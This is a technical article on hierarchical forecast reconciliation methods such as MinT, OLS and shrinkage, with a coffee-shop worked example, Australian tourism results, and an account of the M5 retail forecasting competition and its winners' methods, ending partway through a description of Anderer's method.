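The past errors are usually residuals, the differences between actual sales and the model's one-step-ahead forecasts over the period used to fit it. *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series* (2024) explains that there is often too little data to set some aside for test forecasts. But a flexible model can fit past data better than it predicts new data. Its residuals then understate its errors, and MinT gives that model's forecasts too much weight.

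The sample covariance matrix is rarely usable for a large hierarchy. With p series it has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries, or about 918 million for the 42,840 series in the M5. If there are more series than past observations, the matrix is also singular, meaning it has no inverse. Some combinations of series then seem to have had no error, purely because the history is short.

Shrinkage is the usual remedy, and in recent papers "MinT" without further detail normally means this version. It averages the sample covariance matrix with a diagonal matrix D that contains only the variances:

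Ŵ = λD + (1 − λ)Ŵ₁

where Ŵ₁ is the sample covariance matrix of the one-step-ahead errors and λ is between 0 and 1. The variances stay the same and every covariance shrinks by the same proportion. At λ = 1 the result is variance scaling, and at λ = 0 it is the sample covariance. A formula that Schäfer and Strimmer published in 2005 sets λ from the data, with more shrinkage when the estimated correlations are noisy. In the coffee example, λ = 0.5 would reduce the covariance from 2 to 1 and give forecasts of 104.07, 61.85 and 42.22.

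*Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes shrinkage as a trade-off between bias and variance. Shrinking makes the estimated covariances too small on average but much more stable. The paper also proves that shrinkage is equivalent to a Bayesian estimate with a particular prior distribution.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much estimation noise can increase forecast errors. They tested a relative of MinT that drops the condition SPS = S and regresses each series on the base forecasts for all 112 series in an Australian tourism hierarchy. With ten years of monthly data and no shrinkage, the mean squared error, averaged over all series and horizons, was 4.4 times that of the base forecasts. With the best form of shrinkage, it was about 10% lower than that of the base forecasts.

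*Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) reports that shrinking towards two targets instead of one either brings limited improvement or takes much more computing time. It also notes that there is still no standard way to estimate W for forecasts more than one step ahead.

The common solution is to assume that every entry of W grows by the same factor as the horizon lengthens. That factor cancels out of the formula, so forecasters use the one-step weights at every horizon. This may be a poor assumption for a retailer. Suppose the error variances eight weeks ahead were 20 for the chain, 12 for store A and 15 for store B, because store sales drift while the chain's total stays fairly steady. The chain's best share of the gap would then be 43%, but the one-step weights would still give it 64%.

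### Tests on simulated series and Australian tourism

Wickramasuriya and colleagues tested MinT on artificial series and then on Australian tourism data. Steinmeister and Pauly (2024) describe and adapt the simulations in *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series*. The artificial series had 60, 180 or 300 observations. One design varied the correlation between the bottom-level series in a hierarchy of seven series, another made the aggregates smoother than their components, and others added seasonal patterns or enlarged the hierarchy. Wickramasuriya and colleagues concluded that MinT worked well on both kinds of data. MinT did not improve the forecasts for every series, and it could reduce accuracy at some levels.

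A small simulation by Nguyen and colleagues helps explain when MinT makes a large difference. Two bottom-level series depend on the same hidden factor, and the forecaster uses the correct model to predict each series and their total from their own past values. Over 10,000 forecasts, the mean squared errors of the three series summed to 8.600 for the base forecasts, 8.583 for OLS and 8.569 for MinT with the true W. The three base forecasts contained much the same information, so combining them gained little.

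They then supposed that the forecaster of one of the two bottom-level series knows the next value of the hidden factor. The sum was 7.776 for the base forecasts and 7.508 for OLS, but only 4.343 for MinT, close to the minimum possible of 4. When the factor moves unexpectedly, the informed forecast changes and the other two do not, which opens a gap. MinT closes it mostly by adjusting the two uninformed forecasts. The same might happen at a retailer if one store manager knew about a promotion that the other forecasts left out.

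*Forecasting large collections of related time series* (Hyndman, 2016) presents results for quarterly tourism in Australia, split into 7 states, 27 zones and 82 regions. The base forecasts came from exponential smoothing, and MinT used shrinkage. The table gives root mean squared errors.

| Level | Quarters ahead | Base | Bottom-up | OLS | WLS, variance scaling | MinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
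| Australia | 1 | 1762.0 | 1736.9 | 1747.6 | 1705.2 | 1704.6 |
| Australia | 6 | 1721.2 | 1687.4 | 1706.5 | 1661.2 | 1661.6 |
| Australia | 1–6, average | 1757.3 | 1718.2 | 1741.7 | 1690.6 | 1690.4 |
| States | 1 | 399.8 | 404.3 | 404.5 | 398.8 | 398.8 |
| States | 6 | 401.2 | 401.6 | 404.9 | 398.2 | 398.2 |
| States | 1–6, average | 401.6 | 404.4 | 406.2 | 400.0 | 400.0 |
| Regions | 1 | 93.15 | 93.15 | 93.28 | 93.02 | 92.98 |
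| Regions | 6 | 93.56 | 93.56 | 93.88 | 93.53 | 93.46 |
| Regions | 1–6, average | 93.47 | 93.47 | 93.71 | 93.39 | 93.34 |

Averaged over the six quarters, MinT reduced the error of the base forecasts by 3.8% for the whole country, 0.4% for the states and 0.1% for the regions. It avoided the loss of accuracy that OLS caused at the lower levels. But its results were almost identical to those of variance scaling, so the covariances added almost nothing here.

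Nguyen and colleagues found a different pattern in 112 monthly tourism series from 1998 to 2019, using ARIMA base forecasts. Their figures are percentage changes in mean squared error compared with the base forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Level | Months ahead | Bottom-up | OLS | WLS, variance scaling | MinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 | +53.7 | 0.0 | +23.5 | +13.9 |
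| Australia | 12 | +55.9 | +1.2 | +27.9 | +16.5 |
| States | 1 | +21.2 | −4.4 | +4.5 | +0.2 |
| States | 12 | +19.1 | −4.9 | +4.9 | −0.2 |
| Zones | 1 | +4.3 | −6.3 | −3.8 | −6.4 |
| Zones | 12 | +2.2 | −6.7 | −4.4 | −7.1 |
| Regions | 1 | 0.0 | −4.3 | −3.5 | −4.7 |
| Regions | 12 | 0.0 | −4.1 | −3.4 | −5.0 |
| All series | 1–12, average | +34.2 | −2.4 | +13.7 | +6.0 |

This time using the covariances helped, and MinT beat variance scaling at every level. It was also the best of the four methods for the zones and regions. But over the whole hierarchy it increased the squared error, which it is designed to minimise, by 6%, while the much simpler OLS reduced it. The national series accounts for nearly half of the squared error, and MinT made that forecast considerably worse.

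The bottom-up column suggests that MinT did harm because the regional forecasts added up to a very poor national forecast, and MinT moved the direct national forecast towards it. OLS did little harm because it barely changed the national forecast. In Hyndman's results, the bottom-up national forecast was better than the direct one, so moving towards it helped. If the variances had been known and the forecasts unbiased, MinT would have given the poor regional total little weight. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the base forecasts did not meet the unbiasedness assumption, because each model used only its own series' history.

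MinT still increased the error at the upper levels when the base forecasts came from exponential smoothing, which was more accurate on these data. Averaged over the 12 months, it raised the national error by 10.4% and the state error by 2.3%, but reduced the zone error by 3.2%. The tourism evidence therefore supports MinT more consistently at the detailed levels than at the top.

### Short histories and faulty forecasts

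Steinmeister and Pauly developed a version of MinT for hierarchies with very little history. Their case study covers 110 series of semiconductor sales, with as few as 24 observations to estimate 6,105 variances and covariances. Their iterative method applies MinT to one parent series and its immediate components, then moves on to the next parent, instead of reconciling the whole hierarchy at once. Each step can break sums that an earlier step corrected, so the method repeats the cycle until the forecasts stop changing.

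The iterative method requires many small covariance matrices instead of one large one. A hierarchy in which every series splits into three, four times over, has 121 series and 7,381 distinct variances and covariances. Steinmeister and Pauly count 240 for the iterative method. That count seems to leave out the parents' variances and covariances, but including them raises it only to 400. The method can also use all the data available for each small group, which helps when some series are newer than others, as is often the case with products in a shop. It is not usually faster, because it may need several hundred cycles.

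Steinmeister and Pauly compared the methods on simulated series of 15, 30 and 60 observations, holding back the last four to eight for testing. In many of the scenarios, the iterative method reduced the root mean squared error more than any other. It did best when the base forecasts came from exponential smoothing or ARIMA. Ordinary MinT with shrinkage was generally better when they came from Gaussian process regression, a flexible machine-learning method. Steinmeister and Pauly also recommend ordinary MinT with shrinkage when seasonal effects are strong. They were surprised by how well it performed on such short histories, so a small sample alone is not a reason to rule it out.

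Faulty base forecasts are a separate problem, which more history does not necessarily fix. When errors are uncorrelated, MinT minimises the sum of squared changes to the forecasts, each divided by its error variance. Squaring penalises one large change more than several moderate ones, so MinT spreads the correction across the forecasts. If someone typed the chain's forecast as 210 instead of 110, MinT would raise the store forecasts from 60 and 40 to 77.6 and 62, and both stores would order far too much coffee.

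*Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* replaces the squares with other penalties. One is the absolute size of each change, divided by the standard deviation of the error. In the example, each unit of change then adds 0.25 to the penalty for the chain, 0.5 for A and 0.45 for B. The smallest total penalty therefore comes from subtracting the whole gap from the chain's forecast and leaving the stores at 60 and 40. The Huber penalty is a compromise that squares small changes and treats large ones more like absolute values.

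The absolute penalty works here only because the faulty forecast also has the largest error variance. If someone had typed 160 for store A instead, the same rule would have raised the chain's forecast to 200. With a single gap, there is no way to tell which forecast is wrong. Larger hierarchies have several gaps, and a faulty forecast for one store affects every total that includes it.

In simulations, the robust method lost little accuracy when there were no outliers. At medium and long horizons, the absolute penalty combined with the identity matrix from OLS performed well and was sometimes the best. That combination needs no estimate of W, so it avoids noise in the estimated covariances and the assumption that W keeps the same proportions at every horizon.

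Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya take another approach in *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection*. Their method excludes the base forecasts of badly modelled or hard-to-predict series and adjusts the weights on the rest. The excluded series still receive reconciled forecasts, derived from the others. Choosing which series to exclude is itself a demanding optimisation problem, which they solved with commercial software.

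## What the optimality results guarantee, and when they fail

Forecasters call both OLS and MinT optimal, but the two methods have different guarantees. OLS never increases the summed squared error of the forecasts, whatever sales turn out to be. MinT lowers the expected squared error of every series, but only if the base forecasts are unbiased and the forecaster knows W, the covariance matrix of their errors.

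### Reconciliation as projection

The forecasts in the coffee example are a point in three-dimensional space, with T, A and B as its coordinates. The points that satisfy T = A + B form a plane. Actual sales always lie on this plane because they add up, but the base forecasts (110, 60, 40) do not. In a larger hierarchy, the plane becomes a subspace with one dimension for each bottom-level series. *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) calls this the coherent subspace.

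Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast reconciliation*, showed that many existing methods are projections onto this subspace. A projection leaves any point already in the subspace where it is, as the condition SPS = S requires, and moves other points onto it along a fixed direction, which is all that differs between the methods.

| Method | Direction of movement (T, A, B) | Reconciled forecasts |
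|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | (−1, 0, 0) | 100, 60, 40 |
| OLS | (−1, 1, 1) | 106.67, 63.33, 43.33 |
| MinT, uncorrelated errors | (−16, 4, 5) | 103.6, 61.6, 42 |

OLS projects the forecasts at right angles onto the plane of coherent forecasts, so it moves them the shortest possible distance. MinT moves unreliable forecasts further than reliable ones. Top-down with a fixed split is not a projection onto the plane, because it changes forecasts that are already coherent.

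*Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024) proves that among linear methods only projections keep unbiased forecasts unbiased. The proof requires a method to do this for all possible expected sales. That rules out special cases like the counterexample Nguyen and colleagues give, where two series always have the same expected value, so splitting the total in half is also unbiased.

### Every week or on average

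Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025), in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, trace the OLS guarantee to Pythagoras's theorem. Actual sales lie on the plane and OLS moves at right angles to it, so the base forecasts, the reconciled forecasts and the actual sales are the corners of a right-angled triangle. The line from the base forecasts to the actual sales is the longest side. Squared distance in this space is the summed squared error, so

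summed squared error of base forecasts = summed squared error of OLS forecasts + summed squared changes

In the example, OLS therefore lowers the summed squared error by 33.33, the sum of the squared changes to the forecasts, whatever the stores sell. This result requires no assumptions about bias, variances or the forecasting models.

MinT has no such protection in a single week. Suppose the stores sell 65 and 47 units, which makes 112 for the chain.

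| | T | A | B | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 112 | 65 | 47 | |
| Base forecasts | 110 | 60 | 40 | 78 |
| Bottom-up | 100 | 60 | 40 | 218 |
| OLS | 106.67 | 63.33 | 43.33 | 44.67 |
| MinT | 103.6 | 61.6 | 42 | 107.12 |

The chain's forecast was nearly right, but MinT changed it the most because it had the largest error variance. This week is unusual, since the store forecasts miss by 2.5 and 3.1 standard deviations, but milder cases are common. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 16 for the chain and 4 and 5 for the stores, MinT has a larger summed squared error than the base forecasts in about 24% of weeks, even though it nearly halves that sum on average.

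Wickramasuriya shows that every projection except OLS can increase the summed squared error, and gives a formula for the largest possible increase. In the coffee example, MinT can increase the error by at most 43%, while bottom-up can triple it.

MinT forecasts are guaranteed to be at least as good as the base forecasts every week if each squared error is divided by the error's variance. When errors are correlated, the measure also involves their covariances. By this measure, the base forecasts score 16.3 in the example and the MinT forecasts score 12.3. The 2019 paper that introduced MinT used this result to argue that its forecasts are at least as good as the base forecasts. Panagiotelis and colleagues pointed out that the argument does not extend to ordinary squared error. Wickramasuriya later proved the result for ordinary squared error for each series, but only on average.

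The OLS guarantee covers the summed squared error, not the error of each forecast. In the example, OLS increased the error in the chain's forecast from 2 units to 5.33. The guaranteed improvement can also be tiny. For the chain with 999 products and a gap of 1,000 units, OLS changes each of the 1,000 forecasts by one unit, so the summed squared error falls by 1,000. If the forecast for the total is wrong by 500 units, its squared error alone is 250,000, so the improvement is at most 0.4%.

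The guarantee also does not extend to other ways of scoring forecasts. In *Forecast reconciliation with subset selection*, Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya simulated 500 hierarchies of seven series and deliberately made the forecasts for the total worse. For forecasts one quarter ahead, OLS reduced the total's root mean squared error by 34.8% but increased the error by 45.3% at the middle level and 27.7% at the bottom. The summed squared error fell, as guaranteed, but the average of the seven root mean squared errors rose by 3.1%.

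The guarantee also depends on the constraint being linear. If a retailer forecasts revenue, units and average price, the three must satisfy revenue = price × units, which defines a curved surface. Nespoli and colleagues prove that projection still reduces the error if the surface bends away from the base forecast, but otherwise it may not. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) guarantees an improvement only when the actual values fall within a certain distance of the reconciled forecast.

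### Biased base forecasts

Suppose the forecasts for stores A and B are each 5 units too low on average, while the chain's forecast is unbiased. The gap then averages 10 units, entirely because of the bias in the store forecasts. MinT still subtracts 64% of the gap from the chain's forecast, making it 6.4 units too low on average. Its mean squared error is 5.76 + 6.4² = 46.72, compared with 16 for the direct forecast.

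| Mean squared error | T | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 16 | 29 | 30 | 75 |
| OLS | 19.22 | 6.89 | 7.22 | 33.33 |
| MinT, W from variances | 46.72 | 14.92 | 13 | 74.64 |
| MinT, W from average squared errors | 13.95 | 5.67 | 5.80 | 25.42 |

The last row shows that the harm comes from how the forecaster calculates W. The MinT formula needs the average squares and products of the errors. These equal the variances and covariances when the forecasts are unbiased, but variances leave out any bias. If the forecaster averages the squared errors without first subtracting the mean error, the stores' bias counts as unreliability, and the chain's share of the gap falls from 64% to 12.8%.

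Nguyen and colleagues' formula does not subtract the mean error, but the one in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* does. The choice often makes little difference, because a fitted model's residuals tend to average about zero even if its later forecasts are biased. When they do, neither formula can detect the bias.

Panagiotelis and colleagues recommend correcting the bias before reconciling. In the example, adding 5 to each store's forecast would restore the MinT mean squared errors of 5.76, 3.36 and 4. On Australian tourism data, they found that correcting the bias and then reconciling was more accurate than doing either alone. Wickramasuriya adds that in their results, reconciliation reduced the harm when the correction was poor. But a correction based on past errors works only if the bias persists, and a store that was under-forecast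 during growth may not be under-forecast afterwards.

### Estimated weights

The other condition, that W is known, never holds in practice. How much this matters depends on each forecast's share of the gap. Store A's error variance is lowest when A takes 16% of the gap, and returns to its original value of 4 when A takes 32%. Reconciliation makes any forecast worse if its share is more than twice the best share. The chain's best share is 64%, so any share up to 100% improves its forecast. The most reliable forecasts have the smallest best shares, so a modest error in W can be enough to make them worse.

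Pritularga and co-authors studied estimation error in W in a 2021 paper. Wickramasuriya's simulations show its effects in a hierarchy of 43 series, 36 of them at the bottom level, with positively correlated errors. Wickramasuriya fitted each model to 100 observations, used it to forecast one more, and repeated this 1,000 times. The figures are percentage changes in mean squared error compared with the base forecasts.

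| Method | All series, past data | All series, new data | Middle level, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −38.2 | −4.6 | +20.3 |
| OLS | −18.0 | −4.3 | +6.3 |
| WLS, variance scaling | −48.9 | −14.0 | +4.8 |
| MinT, sample covariance | −60.6 | −15.1 | +3.4 |
| MinT, shrinkage | −55.7 | −17.3 | +0.9 |
| MinT-U | −87.5 | +9.2 | +32.3 |

MinT with shrinkage was the most accurate on new data, so estimation error did not cancel its advantage. But at the middle level it was slightly less accurate than the base forecasts, which could not happen on average if W were known. MinT with the sample covariance matrix fitted past data better than MinT with shrinkage but predicted new data worse, which suggests that some of the correlations in the sample were accidental.

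Estimated weights are most useful when a bad forecasting model also had large errors in the past. Wang and colleagues also degraded the forecasts and past fitted values for one middle-level series. One quarter ahead, OLS increased the bottom-level error by 22.9%, while MinT with shrinkage increased it by only 0.7%, because the series' large residuals reduced the weight given to its forecasts.

### Dropping the unbiasedness condition

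The method in the last row of the table drops the condition SPS = S. Ben Taieb and Koo proposed this approach in 2019. They chose the combination of base forecasts that best predicted actual sales in a period not used to fit the models, accepting some bias in return for lower variance. Wickramasuriya's version, MinT-U, uses past data and fitted values instead of a separate period. It is the regression on all the base forecasts that Nguyen and colleagues tested on tourism data.

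Wickramasuriya proved that if the forecaster knew all the averages involved, MinT-U's expected squared error would be no higher than MinT's for any series. In practice, MinT-U is harder to estimate because it has more coefficients. In the 43-series hierarchy, MinT adjusts each bottom-level forecast using seven gaps, one for each aggregated series, while MinT-U uses all 43 base forecasts. With 100 observations, MinT-U reduced the error on past data by 87.5% but increased it on new data by 9.2%. It did better when some error correlations were negative, reducing the error by 36.7%, compared with 35.0% for MinT with shrinkage. With 300 or more observations, it was generally the best method.

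Panagiotelis and colleagues object that a method loses the guarantees that hold for every outcome if it is not a projection. Wickramasuriya replies that such a method can still improve forecasts on average. For a retailer, the shortage of data is probably a more serious problem, since a large chain has far more series than weeks of sales. Ben Taieb and Koo included a penalty on the coefficients for large hierarchies, and without something similar the method is unlikely to be usable in retail.

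### Constraints or pooled information

Other critics accept the formulas but question why they work. In 2021, Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping presented reconciliation as a form of forecast combination. Their method splits a hierarchy into two-level parts and reconciles each separately, so each bottom-level forecast becomes an average of the direct forecast and indirect ones derived from the levels above. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* argues that this method covers only some of the possible indirect forecasts and relies on simplifying assumptions. It fills that gap by proving that MinT is a set of optimal combinations, so the combination account is now another explanation of MinT rather than a rival to it.

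Reconciliation may change the forecast for bottled water in one store because of forecasts for unrelated products or distant regions, and according to the paper, managers may find this hard to explain or defend. With the combination account, a retailer can list the indirect forecasts and their weights, and so at least see which ones caused the change.

Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies attributed improvements to the adding-up constraint that may have come from pooling information. If the best possible forecasts were all made from the same information, they would add up automatically, because expected values do. In practice, each model usually uses only the history of its own series, so combining the forecasts pools information as well as imposing the constraint.

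This also shows how demanding MinT's unbiasedness assumption is. The errors must average zero, and no series' past sales can help predict them. If last week's sales in store B help predict this week's sales in store A, a model that uses only A's history violates the assumption. Nguyen and colleagues note that only one setting in the 2019 paper's simulation design meets the assumption, and they think it is very unlikely to hold in real data.

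Their alternative, information combination, is MinT-U with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Its forecasts add up without further adjustment because the sales data used to fit the regressions add up. OLS and MinT adjust forecasts only in response to gaps, whereas information combination can also improve forecasts that already add up.

In a simulation with two bottom-level series, information combination with the ideal coefficients had a summed mean squared error of 8.484, compared with 8.569 for MinT. When one forecaster knew the next value of the hidden factor, the error was 3.952 for information combination and 4.343 for MinT. The theoretical minimum was 4, which information combination matched apart from simulation error. MinT could use the informed forecast only through the gap it created between the forecast of the total and the sum of the bottom-level forecasts.

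The method also did better on Australian tourism. With ARIMA base forecasts, the best variant reduced the mean squared error of the national forecast by 6.3%, averaged over 12 months, while MinT increased it by 16.1%. For the regions, it reduced the error by 14.1%, compared with 5.7% for MinT. With exponential smoothing, the same variant reduced the national error by 7.0%, while MinT increased it by 10.4%.

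These results show that pooling information can improve forecasts in ways that the constraint alone cannot. They do not show how much of MinT's benefit comes from pooling and how much from the constraint, since the gaps that MinT uses also contain information from other forecasts. Some of the improvement on the tourism data may instead come from the regressions' intercept, which can correct bias, and from the penalty, which pulls forecasts towards historical averages.

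*Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (Neubauer and Filzmoser, 2024) indirectly supports the information account. It studies a single series added up over time, such as quarterly figures that sum to annual ones, and assumes that each value depends on the one before it plus a random shock. Under this assumption, MinT with the correct models and the true W is identical to bottom-up. The quarterly model already uses all the useful information, so the optimal weight on the annual forecast is zero, even though the constraint still applies. In simulations, the finding extended to more complex models and some misspecified ones. The proof does not cover separate products and stores, but the same logic suggests that reconciliation helps less when the bottom-level forecasts already use information from the whole hierarchy.

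### Forecasts that should not add up

All these results concern squared error. Forecasts tuned to absolute error are medians, and the medians of the parts generally do not sum to the median of the total. Suppose two stores each have a 40% chance of selling one unit of a product on a given day and otherwise sell none, and their sales are independent. The median is zero in each store. But the chance that neither store sells a unit is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the median of their combined sales is one. The forecasts 0, 0 and 1 do not add up, but each is the correct median, so reconciliation has no error to correct.

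| | Store A | Store B | Both stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After OLS | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Mean absolute error of the median | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mean absolute error after OLS | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

OLS keeps its promise and reduces the expected summed squared error, from 1.32 to 0.99. But it increases the absolute error of every forecast.

Stephan Kolassa's *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* (2022) makes the same point with two products whose demand is skewed, each with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The medians sum to 3.356, but the median of total demand is 3.672 if the two demands are independent, 3.420 if they are strongly positively correlated and 3.828 if they are negatively correlated. The gap is larger for the percentage error. The forecasts that minimise it are 0.693 for each product and 2.674 for the total of two independent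 products, nearly twice the sum of 1.386.

Kolassa concludes that squared error is the right measure for coherent forecasts, and that absolute error is acceptable only when demand is distributed symmetrically. Daily sales of one product in one store are not distributed symmetrically. The objection to absolute error also applies to the tourism and prison studies that scored reconciled forecasts by percentage error. It probably matters less there, because the mean and median of large, fairly smooth series are close together.

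Stock levels raise the same problem, because retailers usually hold more than expected demand. If the errors for stores A and B are independent and normal, a retailer needs 63.3 units in A and 43.7 in B, or 107 in all, for a 95% chance of meeting demand at each store. A single warehouse serving both would need only 104.9, since the two stores rarely have unusually high demand in the same week. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, prove that applying OLS, WLS or MinT to such stock levels does not in general give the levels implied by the reconciled forecast distribution.

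Even correctly reconciled mean forecasts can be a poor basis for dividing stock. Hu and Kang describe two stores with expected demand of 40 and 60 units and a total that management has fixed at 85. Demand at the first store is much more variable, so variance-weighted reconciliation takes most of the reduction from it and allocates 28 and 57 units. But running out at the first store costs nine times as much per unit as overstocking, compared with 1.5 times at the second. The division with the lowest expected cost is about 51 and 34 units, and the reconciled division's expected cost is 58% higher.

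## The M5 competition of 2020 and what its winners did

The M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run since 1982, compare forecasting methods by giving every entrant the same data. Earlier rounds used mostly unrelated series. For the fifth, in 2020, Walmart supplied product sales that add up to totals for stores and states, so the M5 was also a large public test of hierarchical forecasting. It drew 7,092 people in 5,507 teams to Kaggle, a website for data science contests, and offered $50,000 in prizes for accuracy. A parallel contest covered forecasts of uncertainty. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), a preprint from that October, reports the results, including the scores below.

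### Ten stores and twelve levels

The data are daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores, four of them in California, three in Texas and three in Wisconsin. The products belong to three categories (foods, household goods and hobbies) and seven departments. Each product in each store has its own bottom-level series, which makes 30,490 series. The organisers used twelve levels of aggregation, grouping sales by place, by type of product or by both.

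| Level | Sales of | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All products in all stores | 1 |
| 2 | Each state | 3 |
| 3 | Each store | 10 |
| 4 | Each category | 3 |
| 5 | Each department | 7 |
| 6 | Each category in each state | 9 |
| 7 | Each department in each state | 21 |
| 8 | Each category in each store | 30 |
| 9 | Each department in each store | 70 |
| 10 | Each product | 3,049 |
| 11 | Each product in each state | 9,147 |
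| 12 | Each product in each store | 30,490 |
| | Total | 42,840 |

The records cover 1,969 days, from 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016. Many products went on sale after the start. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a paper about forecasting software, counts 47.6 million observations at the bottom level, leaving out the days before each product's first sale in a store. Entrants also received weekly prices, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days when each state allowed people to spend food assistance benefits.

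The organisers first released 1,913 days of sales. Until the end of May 2020, teams could submit forecasts for the next 28 days and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers then published those 28 days and asked for forecasts of the final 28, from 23 May to 19 June 2016. This time there was no leaderboard, and each team could enter only one set of forecasts.

### Only bottom-level forecasts counted

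Teams submitted forecasts only for the 30,490 bottom-level series. The organisers added these up to get the forecasts for the other 12,350 series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022, *M5 accuracy competition*). Every entry was therefore coherent, however the team had produced it.

The rule left teams free to forecast bottom-up, top-down or middle-out, or to forecast all 42,840 series and reconcile them. Makridakis and colleagues named this last option and cited the 2011 paper on optimal combination. A team using MinT would have submitted the bottom level of its reconciled forecasts.

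But the rule also means that the entries don't record any disagreement between levels. The organisers' archive, Mcompetitions' *M5-methods*, includes the forecasts of the top 50 teams and 24 benchmarks. Applying OLS or MinT to one of these sets would change nothing, because the forecasts already add up. Anyone who wants to test reconciliation on the M5 data has to make new base forecasts for the upper levels.

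### How the score weights the levels

The organisers scored each series by its root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which here compares the errors over the 28 test days with the daily changes in sales since the series' first sale. They then took a weighted sum:

```
WRMSSE = Σ w_i × RMSSE_i
```

The weight w_i depends on the series' dollar sales in the last 28 days before the test:

w_i = (1/12) × (dollar sales of series i) / (dollar sales of all products in all stores)

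Each of the twelve levels accounts for one twelfth of the score because dollar sales sum to the same amount at every level. When store A sells a packet of coffee for $5, that $5 counts once at each level, including the product's sales in that store, the department's sales, the state's sales and the grand total.

Suppose the hierarchy has only two levels, the chain and its two stores, and store A sells $600 and store B sells $400. The weights are 0.5 for the chain, 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. If their RMSSEs are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the WRMSSE is 0.25 + 0.27 + 0.16 = 0.68, where a lower score is better.

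In the M5, the single series for total sales counts as much as all 30,490 bottom-level series together. Levels 1 to 9 contain only 154 series but make up three quarters of the score. Teams could improve their scores a lot by predicting overall sales correctly, even if their forecasts for individual products were ordinary.

Like squared error, the WRMSSE rewards forecasts of the mean. But it takes a square root for each series before averaging, so the OLS guarantee about the summed squared error does not apply.

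### The five winning entries

All five winners forecast the sales of each product in each store, then added these forecasts up to get those for the other levels. Four used LightGBM and the other used neural networks. LightGBM is a program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree sorts observations by questions such as whether the day is a Saturday or the price has just fallen.

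| Place | Entrant | Models | Loss used in training | Forecasts averaged | Adjustment to upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YeonJun In | 220 LightGBM models: two for each store, each category in a store and each department in a store | Tweedie | 6 | None |
| 2 | Matthias Anderer | 50 LightGBM models: five for each store | Asymmetric squared error | 5 | Tuned to a forecast of total sales |
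| 3 | Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong | 43 recurrent neural networks | Modified Tweedie | 43 | None |
| 4 | Masanori Miyahara | 40 LightGBM models: one for each store and week of the test | Tweedie | 1 | None |
| 5 | Alan Lahoud | 7 LightGBM models: one for each department | Poisson | 1 | Rescaled to recent department sales |

These were global models, trained on hundreds or thousands of series at once. Ma and Fildes use the term "global bottom-up approach" for training global models and adding up their forecasts.

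YeonJun In, an undergraduate in South Korea with little experience of forecasting, won by averaging the forecasts of models trained on different amounts of data. For a food product in one store, the forecast combined models trained on all of the store's products, only its food, and only the product's department. The larger training sets contain more examples, but their products are less alike. In and Jung (2022) call this averaging method partial pooling in *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling*.

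The winner used two models for each pool, which differed in how they handled recent sales. A recursive model forecasts one day, then treats that forecast as actual sales when forecasting the next. It always has recent figures, but its errors can carry into later days. A direct model uses only sales already known when the forecast is made. The winner found that the recursive models were more accurate on past data on average but less stable, and so averaged the two types with equal weights.

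Wellens, Udenio and Boute, in *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting*, trace most of the winner's code to a notebook that another Kaggle user had shared during the competition. The winner extended it with other pools and features. The 220 models contain about 660,000 decision trees. Training one store's recursive model took 10 to 20 minutes on an €11,000 server. Wellens and colleagues estimate the same design would need 231,000 models to cover Walmart's 10,500 stores.

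*Robust recurrent network model for intermittent time-series forecasting* (Jeon and Seong, 2022) builds on DeepAR, a neural network that predicts each day's sales from those of the days before. Such networks normally learn from actual past sales but have to use their own predictions when forecasting. Jeon and Seong reduced this mismatch by also feeding the network sampled predictions during training. They chose which networks to average by calculating the WRMSSE at all levels over many past periods, so sales at the upper levels influenced the choice even though the networks forecast only the bottom level. Miyahara trained a separate model for each of the four weeks, so that no model had to use its own predictions as input.

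The choice of loss function also affects how well the forecasts add up. The Tweedie distribution combines a large chance of zero with a long tail of higher values, much like the daily sales of a slow-selling product. Training with a Tweedie or Poisson loss targets the mean, so it does not produce the zero forecasts that absolute error encourages. In *Forecasting with trees*, Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021) consider the Tweedie loss one reason for LightGBM's success, since LightGBM had it built in and the main neural forecasting packages did not.

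Januschowski and colleagues had expected new ideas for handling the hierarchy and were surprised that the winners mostly ignored the research on it. The winners' methods are well documented because the winners had to hand over their code to collect their prizes. Less is known about the other leading teams, because Makridakis and colleagues obtained descriptions of only 17 of the top 50 entries. Most of these resembled the winning entry.

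### Anderer's alignment with a forecast of the total

Anderer's entry came closest to reconciliation because it used a separate forecast of total sales to adjust the forecasts for individual products. *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts* (Anderer and Li, 2021) describes the three-step method.

First, Anderer trained N-BEATS, a neural network for smooth series, on the 24 series at the top five levels. Only its forecast of total sales went into the adjustment. The forecasts for the other four levels served as a check.

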